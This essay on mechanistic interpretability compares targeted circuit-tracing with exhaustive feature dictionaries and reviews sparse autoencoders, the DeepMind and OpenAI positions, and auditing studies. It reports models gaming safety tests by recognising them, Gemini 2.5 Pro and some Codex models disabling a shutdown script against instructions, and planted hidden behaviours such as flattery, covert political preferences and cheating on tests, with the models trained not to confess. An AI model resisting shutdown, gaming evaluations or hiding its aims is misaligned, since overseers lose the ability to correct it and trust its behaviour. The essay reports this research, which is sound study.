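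The model's preference for the correct verb averaged 3.48 before patching, 3.68 with same-number donors and 3.54 with opposite-number donors. Patching from opposite-number donors therefore made almost no difference, as expected from the proposed circuit. The test covered only certain layers and word positions, so it doesn't rule out contributions from elsewhere in the model.

The circuit worked better for some kinds of sentences than for others. When the researchers patched in activity from other sentence types, their measure of whether the circuit was sufficient ranged from 53% to 97%. It was lowest when a simple sentence supplied the activity for a more complex one.

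*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines which number a language model produces when several would be equally correct. The researchers were unusually careful to separate predictions from later explanations. They wrote down predictions and criteria for success before running the corresponding tests, and they labelled exploratory analyses separately. They claim to have identified components that contribute to the choice, not a complete circuit. They kept the record of their predictions internal, so outsiders can't check it against the published results.

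## The case for targeted and for exhaustive interpretability

Most of the interpretability studies described so far traced one behaviour at a time. Some researchers instead want a catalogue of everything a network represents, much as FlyWire catalogues the neurons of a fly's brain. Connectomics is only a partial guide to choosing between these approaches, because artificial networks differ from brains in ways that affect how much work each approach takes and how useful it is.

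### Wiring that nobody has to trace

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record and alter every unit, and they know the strength and sign of each connection, information that connectomes lack. Laboratories anywhere can also study identical copies of the same network.

Because of these advantages, one of the main reasons for exhaustive connectomics does not apply to interpretability. Biologists image a whole brain partly because imaging is expensive and the same images can serve many later questions. Interpretability researchers already have the complete wiring, so they have no such expense to spread across questions.

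Quick, easy interventions help targeted studies in particular. Turner-Evans and colleagues needed specially bred flies for each cell type they silenced. But someone studying a language model can test a guess about an attention head within minutes, so a wrong guess wastes little time.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can already measure everything in a neural network, so the obstacle to understanding it is its complexity. They compare a theory that describes every detail to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. A network's weights already describe it at that level of detail, so exhaustive interpretability means dividing the network into meaningful parts and describing them all.

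### Parts without clear borders

A membrane marks where a neuron ends, and the neuron's shape and connections help identify its type. The units of a language model have no such types, and one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, which researchers call superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a search for neurons that detect particular properties of text. Deleting a neuron that detected French increased prediction error by 8% in a small model, but by only 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger. In another case, the summed activity of three neurons identified a particular compound word almost perfectly, although such neurons also respond to unrelated phrases.

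Superposition makes exhaustive mapping harder, because researchers have to find good units for the whole network before they can describe them. It also creates a risk for targeted studies, because someone who examines a unit during only one task may label it for that task and miss its other roles.

The same neurons recur from one fly to the next, so a connectome of one female can guide recordings in others, but two networks trained separately may not use matching components. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits often carry out similar algorithms across training and model sizes even when the components change. A targeted study that identifies the algorithm may therefore remain useful for later models, while a list of components would have to be redone.

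A map of one model is exactly right for every copy of that model, whereas no connectome can be exactly right for every member of a species. If thousands of researchers use the same model, they can share the cost of mapping it. But the developer may replace the model before researchers have used the map to study enough questions to justify the expense.

### Feature dictionaries

The closest thing to an exhaustive map of a language model is a feature dictionary. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few features:

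*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *h* is the list of unit activities, each *d* is a feature's pattern across the units, each *z* is that feature's strength, and *c* is a constant offset. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which most of the *z* values are zero.

For example, suppose two units represent three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the offset is zero. The activity (−1, 1.74) could mean that only the second feature is present, with a strength of 2, or that all three are present, with strengths of 1, 3 and 1, because both combinations give the same sum. The autoencoder favours the first reading because it uses fewer features. If the network was using all three, the dictionary would be wrong.

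The autoencoder can reveal unexpected features because researchers don't have to specify which ones to look for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has 16 million entries and one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) has 34 million, of which about 12 million are ever active. These numbers are not counts of the models' features. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, caution that many entries probably overlap.

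### How much a dictionary captures

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the activity they reconstruct, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Activity can vary a great deal without affecting the output, so the dictionaries may explain a different share of the model's behaviour. In one comparison, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output and later activity used two. Disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output after the first token.

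The overall score can also hide errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that dictionaries reconstruct the direction with the most variance almost perfectly, which makes the rest of the reconstruction look better than it is. For example, if this direction holds 60% of the variance and the dictionary fails to explain 10% of the total, nearly all of the error lies in the other 40%. The dictionary therefore misses about 25% of the variance there (0.10 / 0.40).

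A dictionary can also have gaps that are hard to see. It might contain a feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". The autoencoder may use fewer features by representing both facts with the "snake" feature, so the S feature doesn't activate on that word. Because of this effect, called absorption, an inactive deception feature, for example, would not prove that the model had no representation of deception. A newer design reduced one measure of absorption in a small Gemma model from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less variance.

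Helmstaedter and colleagues could support a new cell type by showing that its cells tiled the retina. A rough equivalent for dictionaries is to train a second one from a different random start and see which features recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the recurring features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect, and many responded to rare details of spelling or wording. As a group, though, they occupied similar regions of the activity space each time. The dictionaries divided those regions differently, so the individual features there are partly a product of the method.

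### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends starting from a safety problem and choosing a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress on the problem. For example, the task might be to predict which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

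The team reached this position partly through its own work on feature dictionaries, which took up much of 2024. It often improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity but could not tell how much a better score mattered. Tests on specific tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from dictionary features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this proved largely false. It still considers dictionaries powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already have a question do better to build a dataset about it.

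Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from feature dictionaries worked no better than this simple method. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the misbehaviour rather than revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

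A targeted study can sometimes answer its question without examining the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, stating that shutdown took priority over the maths should stop the resistance, and when they did this, the model complied every time. This explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

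*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that this approach selects methods that beat simpler alternatives, whether or not those methods produce understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by requiring a correct prediction about an intervention. That answer works best when researchers already have a mechanism in mind.

Others worry about discoveries that nobody can plan. One commenter on the DeepMind post noted that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable.

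### The ambitious position

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI had trained the sparse transformers, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one, which hides its real aims. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each result reveals little, and the programmer can keep a false assumption for a long time. Understanding the mechanism would be more like using a proper debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once.

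Gao's other main argument is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks clear measures of success. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also measure a circuit's faithfulness. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field is from full understanding.

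As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuits in sparse models with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven, as Gao acknowledges, because the OpenAI team built new models that were easier to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

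A commenter on Gao's post said that humans cannot fully understand a model. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it could change the answer, which requires knowing the whole model in detail. Weaker, approximate arguments are also difficult, partly because networks compensate for damage, as GPT-2's backup heads do. The commenter still supported much ambitious research because it might apply better to future systems.

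Gao argues mainly for complete explanations, which differ from exhaustive coverage. Gao's team explained a few circuits in great detail, one task at a time, much as Briggman and colleagues did in the retina. A feature dictionary covers far more of a model but gives little information about how the model computes those features. The DeepMind team uses dictionaries for exploration. A researcher can therefore accept Gao's standard of explanation and still choose targeted studies, at least until such studies can be combined into an account of a whole network.

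The strongest argument for exhaustive coverage is that nobody can list in advance every dangerous behaviour a model might have. Targeted tracing of the fly compass left out the EL neurons because nobody had thought to look for them. A targeted study of a model could miss a hidden aim in the same way. Dictionaries have revealed unexpected features, such as ones that represent whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

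An incomplete map might still be useful. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed the prospect of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps. If a dictionary sometimes misses a concept, checking more examples will probably reveal it, but more examples will not help if the dictionary has no entry for the concept. A dangerous concept could be among those with no entry.

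### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditing exercises test whether a map helps people find something they were not told to look for. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another tries to discover it. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found the hidden objective. The DeepMind team praised the exercise but noted that the auditors had a dataset containing obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful searches were therefore, in effect, sophisticated text searches, which might not work on a model whose hidden aim arose by accident.

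In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

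| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many automatically written prompts that begin the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Feature dictionaries gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary, which showed active features related to AI governance. With each of two prompting tools, it succeeded 15 times. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

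The experiment tested one way of using a dictionary. The agent saw only features that were active on 50 general prompts, so those features might not have included any related to a behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. The results also depended heavily on training. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, on which no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

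*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar problem in audits of 163 models with planted biases. The auditing agent's success without interpretability tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model's output described its bias. Audit results can therefore depend on this tendency as well as on the auditor's skill.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for interpretability tools to detect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that had arisen naturally. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out surprising responses. The agent then changed each of those prompts in 5 to 15 ways to find what had caused the response.

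For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Its parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test a feature dictionary and two tools that describe a model's activity in words. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of predictors from two other companies.

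The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One of the verbal tools stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Planted behaviours are often easy to notice because they produce a concept that seems out of place. In the randomNum example, nothing is out of place, because the parameter names are already in the prompt.

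The result counts against reading a catalogue of features to find causes, but it is less informative about tracing circuits. The predictor could read the model's activity but not change it, because intervening could have come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. This ruled out activation patching and similar methods.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one of the verbal tools had done this, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of each behaviour from a description of it. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but they do show that a fair test should compare the tool's suggestions with those of someone who has seen only the behaviour.

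Each full investigation cost about $1 to $2, which also affects the economic case for a shared map. If automatically describing one feature costs one cent, describing the 12 million active features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost $120,000, enough for at least 60,000 investigations. But prompt experiments can't show how the network computes its answer or find a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

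### What counts as evidence for a mechanism

The principles that Hu and colleagues propose for inferring mechanisms apply to both approaches and expose weaknesses in each. One is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A dictionary is based on the assumption that features are the right units, and the study of GPT-2's name circuit was based on the assumption that attention heads were. Either assumption could lead researchers to miss a mechanism that is organised differently.

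They also distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses. A language model may represent a property of a sentence that has no effect on its answer. A dictionary entry doesn't show whether the model uses a feature, so researchers have to change the feature and see what effect that has.

Even then, they need to find out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from the mouse brain, where neurons on both sides of the motor cortex are active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could not have learned this from a complete list of the active neurons, or by silencing only one side.

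Hu and colleagues propose a way of reasoning but do not test whether researchers who follow it make fewer mistakes. The standards they propose are easier to apply to one circuit than to millions of features, because each feature would need its own interventions. Targeted studies are therefore better suited to establishing mechanisms, even if an exhaustive map is the better source of candidate mechanisms.

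### One map, many questions

Researchers can also build a general map and use it to answer one question at a time, as they do with attribution graphs. The features come from a dictionary-like network that covers the whole model, but each graph includes only the features that matter for one prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that in related methods, researchers can calculate the strength of each connection once for all prompts, so only the features' activity changes between prompts. The fly studies similarly combined a reusable connectome with new recordings.

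The quality of the general map limits every answer that depends on it. In one study of subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 100 dictionary features explained most of a small model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and recovered only about a fifth of the performance. The model also worked badly when they removed the activity that the dictionaries did not reconstruct, so even the larger circuits relied on activity that nobody had explained.

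A narrower map can be more accurate. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general ones from Gemma Scope. On the GPT-2 name task, dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences also did better in causal tests than those trained on general text, though some of that advantage may have come from extra tuning. But a narrow dictionary is less likely to reveal anything outside its subject, so researchers lose some of the chance of surprise that made an exhaustive map attractive.

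Another compromise is to search broadly for questions and answer them with targeted experiments. Karvonen and colleagues did this without looking inside the model, by screening thousands of responses and then testing individual causes. A feature dictionary could help with the search by flagging unusual activity even when the response looks normal. Patching could then test whether the flagged features affect what the model does. Researchers could check whether the dictionary is worth the effort by running the same search with and without it and comparing how many confirmed causes each finds.
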